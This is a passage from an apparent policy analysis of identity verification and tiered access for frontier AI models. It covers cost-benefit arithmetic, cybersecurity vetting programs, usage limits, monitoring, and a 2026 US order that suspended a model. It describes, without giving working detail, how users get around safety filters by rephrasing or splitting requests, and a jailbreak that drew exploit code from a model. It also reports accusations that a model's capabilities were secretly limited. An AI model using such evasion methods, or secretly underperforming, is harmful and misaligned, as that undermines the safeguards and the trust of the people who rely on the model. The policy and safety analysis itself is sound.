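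After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. If such an outbreak killed 100,000 people, that revision would lower the expected loss by about $900 million, using Righetti's value for each life. This is about 70 times the cost of the broad check. Individual forecasts varied far more than the median moved. Before seeing the results, a quarter of the forecasters put the chance at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more.

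The trial is only mildly reassuring about current models, which are much more capable. Novices have already done far better on tasks that need only a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI could bring people with little biology training up to expert level or beyond.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts, who put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, and at 0.4% if safeguards were also in place. The safeguards were keeping model files private, making models harder to trick, and requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. None was an ID check on AI users, so providers can't attribute that reduction to their own checks.

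Ordinary and catastrophic harm are clearer when calculated separately, because catastrophic harm would dominate a single total. FinCEN did something similar when it left terrorism out of its break-even calculation and discussed it alongside. If ordinary harm already justifies a check, nobody needs to settle the argument about epidemics. Suppose it doesn't, because the 50 blocked misusers would each have done only $50,000 of harm. The check then prevents $2.5 million of harm, which is $9.5 million less than it costs. To make up the difference, it would have to reduce Righetti's $100 billion risk by about one part in 10,000, and experts can debate whether that is believable.

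Some people would give catastrophes even more weight. The calculation treats a 1% chance of a million deaths as equal to 10,000 certain deaths, but a society might reasonably do more to avoid the first, since an epidemic that killed a million people could overwhelm its hospitals and government.

### When misusers adapt

The formula assumes that a and d stay fixed at each level of strictness, but misusers learn to evade checks. If the broad check blocks 50 extra misusers in its first year, it might block 25 in the second and 5 in the third as resellers find ways around it. New applicants keep arriving, so the cost stays at $12 million a year. The break-even is $240,000 in the first year, $2.4 million in the third, and $450,000 over all three years combined. A provider should therefore repeat the calculation regularly and drop a check that has stopped working.

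The number of blocked misusers may also fall because casual misusers have heard about the check and no longer apply, which would be a good result. A rising black-market price for verified accounts would be evidence for this explanation.

### When the lost users are defenders

The calculation so far assumes that turning away a legitimate user harms nobody else. That assumption is often wrong in cybersecurity, because the refused user might have fixed a flaw before a criminal found it. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) calls the result an "offensive overhang", in which organizations become more vulnerable because attackers use AI capabilities that defenders don't have. It criticizes developers for often basing access decisions on possible misuse without assessing whether defenders could use the capability safely.

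The cost of the check should therefore include the harm that lost defenders would have prevented. If 50 of the 500 people lost in the narrow example were defenders, and each would have prevented $100,000 of damage, the cost would rise by $5 million. The break-even would rise from $37,600 to about $163,000 per misuser, or $813,000 with a displacement share of 0.8. The narrow check did better because it covered few people, but in cybersecurity those people include many of the defenders.

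In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) reports that security teams at Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks have OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, while access through the public API remains closed. O'Shei accepts that this gives major vendors a useful head start, but worries about the independent maintainers of the open-source software those companies rely on, who might be left out. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may have no corporate account to verify, and a flaw in that program can affect thousands of organizations.

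Timing matters too. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) argues that increasingly restrictive models hamper security teams responding to an attack. Bianco's complaint is about restrictions in general, but a two-week wait for vetting would have the same effect on a team that applied during a break-in.

Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, goes further and argues that advanced cybersecurity capabilities should be widely available in closed models, with monitoring to catch abuse. He points out that defenders far outnumber attackers, and that attackers can already use open-weight models that nobody monitors. In terms of the formula, he thinks d is close to 1 and excluding defenders does a lot of harm.

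If he is right about both, no strict check on these capabilities could do more good than harm. He also argued in July that attackers were unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, but in November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre named resold access as one of the causes of the rise in attacks. Defenders also need time and staff to use what they are given. His argument is strongest for capabilities that open-weight models already match and for defenders who can act quickly.

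### Which inputs are guesses?

| Input | State of the evidence for AI |
|---|---|
| N, legitimate applicants | Providers can estimate it well from their own records |
| M, misusers | A guess, because providers see only the misusers they catch |
| r, legitimate users lost | Providers could estimate it from refusals and abandonment, but they don't publish the figures |
| b, value of access | A guess, though surveys and the prices of rival models could narrow it |
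| c, cost per check | The best-known input, from contractors' fees and users' time |
| a, misusers admitted | A guess, with some evidence from verified accounts that providers later ban |
| h, harm per misuser | A rough estimate for fraud, a guess for cyberattacks and epidemics |
| d, displacement share | A guess, since the best measurements come from adult websites |

Even specialists have trouble estimating h. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) splits the expected damage from cyberattacks into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage per success. Murray and colleagues asked nine experts how AI would change each factor in one type of attack. The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage than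 about the chance of success. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

Errors in several inputs multiply. If the broad check costs $5 million to $32 million and blocks 20 to 100 extra misusers, with a displacement share between 0.3 and 0.9, the break-even could be anywhere from $71,000 to $16 million per misuser. A spammer who does $1,000 of harm is still far below that range, so the check isn't worth imposing to stop spam. A ransomware gang that would extort $2 million falls within the range, and a provider can't tell whether the check is worthwhile against such gangs until somebody measures how many legitimate users the provider loses and how much of the blocked harm moves elsewhere.

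## Can checks be made lighter for most users without admitting more misusers?

A lighter check usually admits more misusers. It can still be the better choice if those extra misusers can do little harm, for example because the provider limits how much they can use a model or reserves its most dangerous abilities for vetted users. Bankers call this the risk-based approach, in which checks get stricter as risk rises.

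### Why banking rules now encourage lighter checks

In February 2025, FATF, which sets global standards against money laundering, changed its first recommendation. Countries must now allow and encourage simpler checks where the risk is lower, and banks must consider varying their checks with the risk. FATF also replaced "commensurate" with "proportionate", meaning that a measure should match the level of risk and effectively reduce it.

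The change for supervisors may matter more. They now have to consider what a bank has already done to reduce a risk, to avoid pushing banks into excessive checks. Countries could allow lighter checks before 2025, but banks were reluctant to use them because of the same fear of fines that led them to drop whole groups of customers. AI providers have a similar reason to be too cautious, because the press reports attacks that used their models but not students who gave up halfway through a form.

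FATF also stopped treating remote sign-up as a warning sign in itself, and now considers it potentially higher risk only if the bank hasn't taken suitable precautions. This is relevant to AI providers because practically all their users sign up remotely.

FATF's follow-up guidance from June 2025 describes how some countries apply the approach. In Sweden, asylum seekers can open bank accounts because the Migration Agency confirms their identities to banks online. The Dutch Association of Banks published a guide for banks whose customers have links to countries on an EU high-risk list. It sorts the customers' situations into low, neutral and high risk, and describes how a bank should handle each. An AI provider could treat users with Russian passports in the same way, giving an ordinary check to one who has lived in New Zealand for years and a closer check to one with recent logins from Moscow.

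### Accounts that can do less

Banks can also ask for less proof and give the customer a more limited account. Legal Wires' *Financial Inclusion vs. KYC* cites an estimate that 400 million Indians had none of the accepted identity documents in 2002, when the Reserve Bank of India issued its first KYC rules. In January 2011 the Reserve Bank created "small accounts" for people without these documents. Customers vouch for their own details, and the account is limited to a balance of 50,000 rupees (about $1,100 at the time), withdrawals of 10,000 rupees a month, and incoming payments of 100,000 rupees a year.

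A launderer who wanted to move $1 million a year through small accounts that can each take in only about $2,200 would need about 450 accounts and enough people to open them. The limits offer much less protection against someone who needs only one small payment, such as an extremist buying a weapon. AI misuse varies in the same way, from distillers who need millions of answers to people who need only one conversation.

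According to FATF, retail banks in Singapore offer limited accounts to people whose identity isn't in doubt but whose history worries the banks, such as those who have committed serious financial crimes. The accounts cover basic needs, and the banks monitor them more closely than usual. The banks must document their risk assessments and provide a clear review process when they reject a customer or close an account.

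An AI provider could do something similar with a user it suspects, by moving them to a less capable model and watching the account while it investigates. The user could keep working in the meantime. This would be appropriate for people whom Anthropic now bans after a passport check, but not for a suspected distiller, who would keep collecting answers from whichever model was available.

### What did India's electronic checks achieve?

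More than a billion Indians have an Aadhaar number, a national ID linked to fingerprints and other biometric data. A bank can check it electronically in moments, using a fingerprint or a one-time code sent to the customer's phone. Under rules from 2016, a customer who gave only the code could open an account that was allowed to hold twice as much money, and receive twice as much each year, as a small account. The bank had to freeze the account after a year unless the customer completed a full check. In 2018 the Supreme Court struck down the provision that let private companies insist on Aadhaar, and since 2019 banks have been able to use it only for customers who volunteer it.

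About 90% of Indian adults now have an account. Rai (2024), in *Digital transformation and the paradox of financial inclusion in India*, attributes the rapid growth between 2011 and 2021 mainly to orders from the government and the central bank rather than to the cheap electronic checks. Both institutions wanted accounts into which the state could pay welfare benefits. Aadhaar helped, but mostly because people showed the card to a bank clerk like any other ID.

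Many of the new accounts then sat idle. The share of inactive accounts was far above the average for middle-income countries, and Indians also made fewer regular deposits, withdrawals and digital payments. Rai (2024), in *Economic Development and Digital Transformation*, explains that banks had little commercial reason to serve these customers well because price rules limited what they could earn on the accounts. Use may have grown since 2021, when Rai's comparison ends.

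If an AI provider replaced its passport check with a quicker one, the number of new accounts alone would not show whether the old check had kept out people who needed the model. The provider would also have to check how many of the new users were still using it some months later.

### Who gets the hacking models?

OpenAI and Anthropic use a risk-based approach for cybersecurity. Anyone can use their general models to write and review code, but filters stop many requests that an attacker might make. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the company's public models "block most cyber work". Security professionals can apply to have some of these filters relaxed.

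OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak, in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a few organizations. In April, it announced that it was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026).

Anthropic began more cautiously. In April it gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and it later expanded the program to roughly 200, according to *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026). Other vetted security teams could get reduced filters, but only on Anthropic's weaker Opus and Sonnet models. In June, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic was working on a standard scheme for Mythos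 5 but had no clear timeline. Anthropic opened a three-tier scheme on 6 October.

The table combines the rules on OpenAI's help page in November with those in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* in December.

| Tier | Who can apply | What the company checks | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Standard | Anyone | Ordinary sign-up checks | Code review, patching and planning, with the usual filters |
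| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults and organizations | For individuals, identity, a paid plan and a physical security key; for organizations, who they are and what security work they do | Fewer refusals on several general models, for work such as malware analysis |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organizations | Stronger verification and tighter access controls | Specialized hacking models, and fewer refusals on the newest general models |
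| Anthropic Defense | Individuals and organizations | Identity or business records, a description of the work, and account security | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models for incident response, malware analysis and confirming flaws |
| Anthropic Red Team | Organizations, up to 75 users | Evidence of real testing work, plus background checks on staff | Authorized break-in tests and attack tools |
| Anthropic Specialized | Organizations, up to 25 users | In-depth review with the US government | Tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |

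A physical security key is a small device that a user needs to sign in. It protects a vetted account from a thief who has only the password and would otherwise get everything the vetting unlocked. It also makes an account more awkward to share or resell. But it adds a purchase to onboarding, and someone who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account for good.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how three access tiers differ. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a program that exploits a published software flaw. A defender might need such a program to test a repair. The version for vetted users wrote it but refused to run the attack on a live website, which only GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed to do.

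The step from Blue to Red is much larger than the step from Standard to Blue, at least for advanced work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of the company's models on requests such as getting around a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its standard filters and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only with Red access, completed 95.0%. Blue may still help a lot with malware analysis and other defensive work that the test didn't cover.

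Anthropic's scheme started narrower than OpenAI's but is now more generous to individuals in one respect. A bug hunter with a paid plan can apply for Defense access and use the Mythos models. OpenAI's Blue access doesn't relax the filters on its newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, for individuals.

Neither company appears to have published how many people its current tiers have admitted or refused. The evidence of what vetted users can achieve is better. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, or about 645 for each of roughly 200 partners. Anthropic thinks the true total is at least five times higher, because its survey covered only some partners. These figures come from the company, and finding a flaw helps only once someone fixes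 it. Even so, they suggest that wrongly refusing one capable security team can leave hundreds of flaws undiscovered.

### What defenders complain about

In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across frontier models. OpenAI acknowledges that security researchers met persistent refusals even from GPT-5.5-Cyber, which only vetted users could access. The model completed 57.3% of the advanced requests in the company's test.

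Waiting times depend on the tier. In October, an earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* set a target of seven business days for all applications. By December, Anthropic aimed to decide on Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, but warned that high demand was delaying Red Team reviews. It sets no target for the Specialized tier. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait, which is a sensible way to make a slow review less disruptive. A team responding to a break-in could still lose two days, so it would do better to apply before it needs access.

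Security firms that work for clients need a second approval, which takes about another week, because the first covers only work on their own systems. A small testing firm without a recognized accreditation can qualify for the Red Team tier with a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and a recent sample of its work. This opens the tier to firms that can't afford accreditation. Independent researchers can't apply for the top tiers at either company, however good their record.

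As with its API checks, OpenAI won't override or explain a refusal. The company also removed Blue access from some individuals because of a fault in its verification process. It apologized but told them to reapply under the current rules, with no guarantee of regaining access. Anthropic lets refused applicants reapply after seven days.

OpenAI argued in April that nobody should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and said it would therefore rely on objective criteria and automated identity checks instead of manual decisions. Its later rules leave more room for judgment. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, and it requires separate approval for its strongest hacking model.

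Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that releasing Mythos widely would require safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to let defenders work, and that it believed no AI developer had built such safeguards. It may refuse organizations whose identity it can't confirm or whose government could compel them to hand over access. It is also more careful with organizations that mainly serve armies, spy agencies or police forces, since they might use a defensive tool for other purposes.

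Both companies also let people benefit from the restricted models without using them directly. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a partner program in which approved security firms use its models to protect customers who never get access themselves. In August, Anthropic added Mythos 5 to its Claude Security product and announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). OpenAI has since committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and other support for essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). A hospital that would never pass a Red review can get its systems tested through a partner, if it can find and afford one.

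### Spending limits that rise with good conduct

Providers can start every new account with a low limit and raise it as the user pays their bills and follows the rules. Google does this with the Gemini API, where developers get higher spending caps after making payments and waiting for a set time. These limits mainly hinder people who need a lot of answers, such as distillers, spammers and resellers.

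Suppose a distiller wants 10 million answers in 30 days. If new accounts can make 50 requests a day and established accounts can make 500 (both limits are invented), it needs about 6,700 new accounts or 670 established ones. If the provider usually bans abusive accounts within a week, few will last long enough to earn the higher limit, so limits and bans reinforce each other.

The spring 2026 campaign against Claude, at about 26 exchanges per account a day, would have stayed under even the lower limit. A limit low enough to affect it would also interrupt an ordinary programmer within a morning's work. The limit would work better if each account were hard to open, which is a reason to keep some proof of identity for people who want higher volumes.

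Spending limits don't stop a misuser who needs only one conversation. They also hold back honest new users, such as a startup whose app becomes popular overnight. Providers could let these users choose between waiting and showing an ID, as Indian banks do when a customer wants to lift the limits on a basic account. No AI provider appears to have published figures on how much abuse such limits prevent, so the case for them rests mostly on this kind of arithmetic.

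### Monitoring how people use a model

Monitoring has the best record against distillation, since it exposed the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026. It can also catch a vetted user who turns to crime or a thief who has taken over an honest person's account.

Both companies monitor even the users they have vetted. Anthropic requires members of its verification program to let it keep their data, unless they have an exemption. It excludes most customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, because Bedrock doesn't yet let people review requests flagged by automated systems. In April, OpenAI warned that it might limit its permissive models where it can't see how customers use them.

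Monitoring can let a provider stop a long hacking operation partway through, but the provider may not read a single dangerous answer until after the user has copied it. Monitoring is also weak against misusers who spread their work over several providers, because each provider sees only a part that looks harmless. And it makes mistakes, which may explain some of the bans Anthropic has overturned on appeal.

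Replacing an ID check with monitoring also reduces privacy, and users who dislike handing over a passport may dislike having a stranger read their conversations even more. But providers already scan requests for abuse, so for most people the additional loss of privacy would be small.

### Filters on dangerous requests

A filter screens requests rather than identities, so it also works on resold and stolen accounts. It is most useful when few honest people need the blocked answer. In June, Anthropic released a single model in two forms. The public got Fable 5 with filters on, and a small group of vetted defenders got Mythos 5 with some of them lifted.

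Anthropic expected Fable 5's filters to trigger in less than 5% of sessions, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In a million sessions, that would mean fewer than 50,000 interrupted, presumably mostly for honest users. Most people lose only one answer when a filter triggers, but they can lose access to the whole model if they fail an ID check. Filters are a much heavier burden for security professionals, who make the kind of requests that trigger them all day, so a vetted tier is worth the paperwork for them.

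Filters can't stop distillation, since each request may be ordinary. Attackers can also get around filters by rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking pieces. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers found a range of weaknesses in the company's filters, both before and after deployment. Anthropic used the findings to improve them, but a filter that works now may fail when someone finds a new way around it.

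GPT-5.6 Sol's 1.5% completion rate suggests that the standard protections stop nearly all plain requests for advanced attacks. Most of that protection seems to come from the model's own training, because the rate rose only to 2.0% when OpenAI removed the separate filters for Blue users. The test doesn't show how the model would respond to an attacker who kept trying.

### Letting an institution vouch

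A university or employer often knows far more about a person than a passport shows. Feldman, Feldman and Antón (2026) propose using this knowledge to control access to AI tools that design proteins or predict their structure. They argue that filters alone work poorly in biology, because nobody can reliably predict what a new protein will do and a new threat may not resemble anything on a list of known threats.

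The proposal's three tiers are successive safeguards rather than levels of access, so an attacker would have to get past all three. Research institutions first vet their own staff and take responsibility for them. Software then compares the tool's output with known biological sequences and checks it for signs of a dangerous function. Finally, the provider watches for behavior that doesn't match the research the user declared.

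The proposal needs no new law and would spare most academic biologists a separate check by every provider. No trial has yet tested how well it would work. It also depends on institutions spotting dangerous researchers, which they don't always do. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. His employer would presumably have vouched for him.

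Vouching can also exclude people who have nobody to vouch for them. Indian banks once required an existing account holder to introduce each new customer, which kept out poor villagers who knew nobody with an account. A later rule worked better for people in self-help groups, which are savings clubs of 10 to 20 members. Since 2013, banks have been able to open an account for such a group after checking only its officers. An open-source project could vouch for its regular contributors in a similar way, even if the project had no business records.

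An institution that vouches carelessly gives misusers an easy way in, much as Anthropic's special programs for education and startups did for fraudsters. Providers could limit this by suspending an institution's right to vouch if several of its members misuse a model. This would give universities a reason to be careful, though it might also make them refuse to vouch for an honest student with an unusual project.

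MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that Anthropic has planned a similar scheme for selected biology researchers. These researchers would use Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry filters but with its cybersecurity filters on. Keeping the permissions separate is sensible, because a virologist's credentials are no reason to trust them with hacking tools.

### Proving one fact without giving a name

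A digital credential could let people prove that they are adults or live in a supported country, without saying who they are. A government office or bank that has already checked a person's passport puts a signed digital statement on their phone. When an AI provider asks whether the user is over 18, the phone sends a mathematical proof that the statement is genuine and that the answer is yes, without revealing the user's name, face or birth date.

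The same method can limit each person to one account. The phone generates a code that stays the same for each provider but differs between providers. Signing up again with the same credential would produce the same code, so the provider could refuse second accounts and returning banned users. Nobody could use the codes to link a person's accounts at different providers.

These credentials could therefore hinder resellers and spammers about as much as a passport check does, without creating a collection of passport photos for thieves to steal. They would also help dissidents and others who can't safely give their name. But they don't show what a person intends to do, and people could rent them out, as sellers already do with verified Claude accounts. Some people might be more willing to rent out a credential that didn't have their name attached.

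The main drawback is that the provider would have no name to give the police if someone used a model to plan an attack. The office that issued the credential could keep a way to identify the user under a court order, but that would give much less protection to a dissident who fears the government seeking the order.

A 2024 EU law requires member states to offer digital identity wallets, which should let people share only selected facts about themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic still accept only physical documents for identity checks, so neither company has results showing whether misusers would find digital credentials harder or easier to abuse than a passport.

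## Should companies or governments decide how strict the checks are?

AI companies mostly decide for themselves how strictly to check their users. The level that suits a company can be too lax or too strict for everyone else, which is a reason for governments to step in. But the US government's intervention in June 2026 weakened the case for government involvement.

### What a company leaves out of the calculation

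In the earlier worked example, a stricter check on all applicants cost $12 million a year and blocked 50 more misusers. The company's own costs would be smaller. Suppose it makes $60 a year in profit on each customer, and applicants' time accounts for half of the $2 million in checking costs (these figures are also invented). The company then loses $3 million in profit from 50,000 lost customers and pays $1 million for the checks, for a total of $4 million. Its accounts don't include the $10 million in value that those customers lose.

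The company bears even less of the harm, most of which falls on strangers. If each of the 50 misusers would do $400,000 of harm and none of them moved elsewhere, the stricter check would prevent $20 million of harm, well above the cost even after adding the company's lost profit. But if lawsuits and bad publicity cost the company only 5% of that $20 million, it would spend $4 million to save $1 million, so it would keep the laxer check.

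Now suppose the 50 are distillers, who would cost the company $10 million in sales by copying its model. The stricter check leaves the company $6 million better off, so the company adopts it even though legitimate users still lose more than $10 million. Customers might also have gained from cheaper copies. Distillation can do wider harm, since a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, but the company would have a reason to block it even without that harm.

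Companies also gain from looking safe. If 40 of the 50 blocked misusers continue their misuse with a rival's model, the public gets only a fifth of the benefit, but the company avoids bad publicity in all 50 cases.

Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a company restricts a model for safety or for profit. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic retreated after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". But companies do sometimes accept commercial disadvantages for the sake of safety. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says this "carries real costs for us with customers".

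Competition discourages companies from being the first to tighten their checks. Suppose a provider would lose 5% of its customers if it tightened alone, but only 2% if its main rival did the same. Both companies might accept a rule that applied equally to both, even though neither would tighten its checks voluntarily. They also may not be free to coordinate on stricter checks. Egan and Heim (2023) note in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that US antitrust law may restrict competitors from sharing even the information they need to catch evasive customers.

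### How an order about foreigners shut out everyone

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. That Friday evening, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter forbidding it to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a license. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, though export rules generally exempt permanent residents.

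*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Anthropic therefore withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available.

Lutnick's letter didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic learned that the government was reacting to a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had used it to make Fable 5 find software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

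*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the administration's side, as given by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said officials imposed controls only after Anthropic refused their request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration.

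Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. At the time of the shutdown, the government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter dated 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the decision. They also asked whether unrestricted models had the same abilities and what would persuade him to lift the controls.

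The legal basis for Lutnick's order was uncertain too. US export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether answering a prompt releases anything, since the user never sees the model's files. The Commerce Department has also classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as Russia and China, but his order also covered Canadians.

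The argument for controlling some answers is stronger. Just Security points out that a foreign adversary doesn't need a model's files if it can get code for a missile guidance system through an ordinary chat window. Rozenshtein thinks export law arguably covers such outputs. But this only justifies controlling a small share of requests, and a filter can do that without knowing anyone's nationality.

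### What the shutdown did to customers, and how it ended

Businesses lost the models without warning. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to look for the models in sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents, some of which might switch to the newest model automatically. If access had been restored only for Americans, a company could have broken the rules if a shared tool passed a foreign contractor's request to Fable 5, even if the contractor had no Claude account.

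The think tank CEPA judged that the order ended up hurting cyber defenders. Competitors abroad also saw an opportunity. Lawfare reports that the Japanese developer Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

The government first restored access to approved organizations. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote on 26 June that organizations on an approved list no longer needed a license for Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that the exemption also covered their foreign employees. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

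Before then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupts harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and work with it on standards for future releases. It also offered to let officials test its most capable models earlier. The changes it announced did not include a nationality check.

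### Did Anthropic need better identity data?

Desai (2026) argues in *The Access Layer Is Now a National Security Asset* that many AI providers can't reliably tell who is using their advanced models. Desai runs Prove, which sells identity verification. Forrester's *Total Recall* suggests that providers might have to collect citizenship details, including those of their business customers' employees.

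This would be an enormous task. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. If 100 million of them each spent five minutes on a check, it would take more than 8 million hours in total. The most accurate system in the GSA study wrongly rejected 10.5% of people on the first attempt. At that rate, it would wrongly reject more than 10 million of these 100 million users on their first attempt.

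Identity documents might not show whether a user is a US citizen or permanent resident. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* points out that driver's licenses in most US states don't show citizenship, and that foreigners on a visa can get one. A French passport doesn't show whether its owner is a permanent US resident. *The Fable 5 Shutdown*, from the newsletter privacypointers, adds that providers collecting passports would take on new duties to limit how they use and store them.

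Others concluded that nationality was the wrong test. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, notes that Anthropic didn't ask for nationality at sign-up, and that an American with access could forward the answers to a foreigner. The professional association ISACA observes that blocking a location is easier than blocking a nationality, but a VPN can get around a location block.

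The second conclusion fits the case better, because an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. Anthropic fixed it with a filter that applies to everyone, and foreign users then regained access to Fable 5 without showing a passport.

The first conclusion is still partly useful. The government could identify the organizations that regained access to Mythos 5 early, and was willing to trust them to take responsibility for their own staff. A provider with good records of its business customers might be able to keep some of them connected during a future order, if the government accepted those records. It wouldn't need a passport from everyone who uses a chatbot for everyday tasks.

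### Which laws would require checks?

Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal would have companies that rent out computing power check only customers using at least as much computation as it took to train a model like GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. Providers already count chip-hours for billing, so they could issue warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold and cut off anyone who reached it without completing the checks. Customers would identify their directors and owners and outline what they planned to do. Providers would report high-risk customers to the government, but wouldn't need to look at customers' code or data.

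The burden would be small because few customers come near the threshold. But a customer could stay under it by splitting a project among several accounts or companies, as some people split bank deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. The proposal also doesn't cover the use of finished models, so it wouldn't identify a scammer or distiller sending requests to Claude. AI providers could still copy the idea of reserving the heaviest checks for a few high-risk customers and reviewing the threshold regularly.

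In January 2024 the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a much broader rule, under which US cloud companies would verify the identity of foreign customers. The law firm Blank Rome explains that the companies and their foreign resellers would also have to report foreigners training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule would let the department restrict access for particular people or countries. To work out which customers were foreign, a cloud company would probably have to ask all of them for some information.

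This rule doesn't appear to have taken effect. In March 2025, AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, still listed the Department of Commerce rule as proposed. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a 2026 guide from a seller of identity checks, also treats the final rule as yet to come. President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal in January 2025. But the other, which Trump himself issued in 2021, rests on a national emergency that remains in force under Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026).

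The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let the government extend export controls to technology that people use remotely. Officials would first have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Supporters mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) wants cloud providers to run KYC checks to prevent such rentals. Depending on its final wording, the bill could strengthen the legal case for an order like the one in June. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* criticizes the Senate version's definition of cloud infrastructure as too narrow, so that version may not cover access to finished models.

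The GUARD Act, a bill meant to protect children, could affect far more people because it would require AI chatbot companies to verify users' ages. A committee sent an amended version to the full Senate in May 2026, according to the U.S. Senate's *S. 3062* (2025). IBTimes UK's *What Is GUARD Act?* reported that the bill would cover almost any system that answers open-ended questions, including homework tools and AI search, and that typing in a birth date wouldn't be enough. If companies met the requirement by asking for ID, nearly every adult user would have to go through an identity check.

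Other American proposals regulate developers instead of users. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would require companies to report serious safety incidents and provide for independent verification. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), Anthropic has proposed limiting government action against advanced models to imminent, catastrophic risks.

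Since January 2023, China has required providers of services that generate text, images or audio to verify users' real identities, for example through a phone number, which people in China can get only by showing ID. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it has no general requirement to check users' identities. Britain's Online Safety Act requires age checks for pornography, including AI-generated material.

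### What would a common minimum improve?

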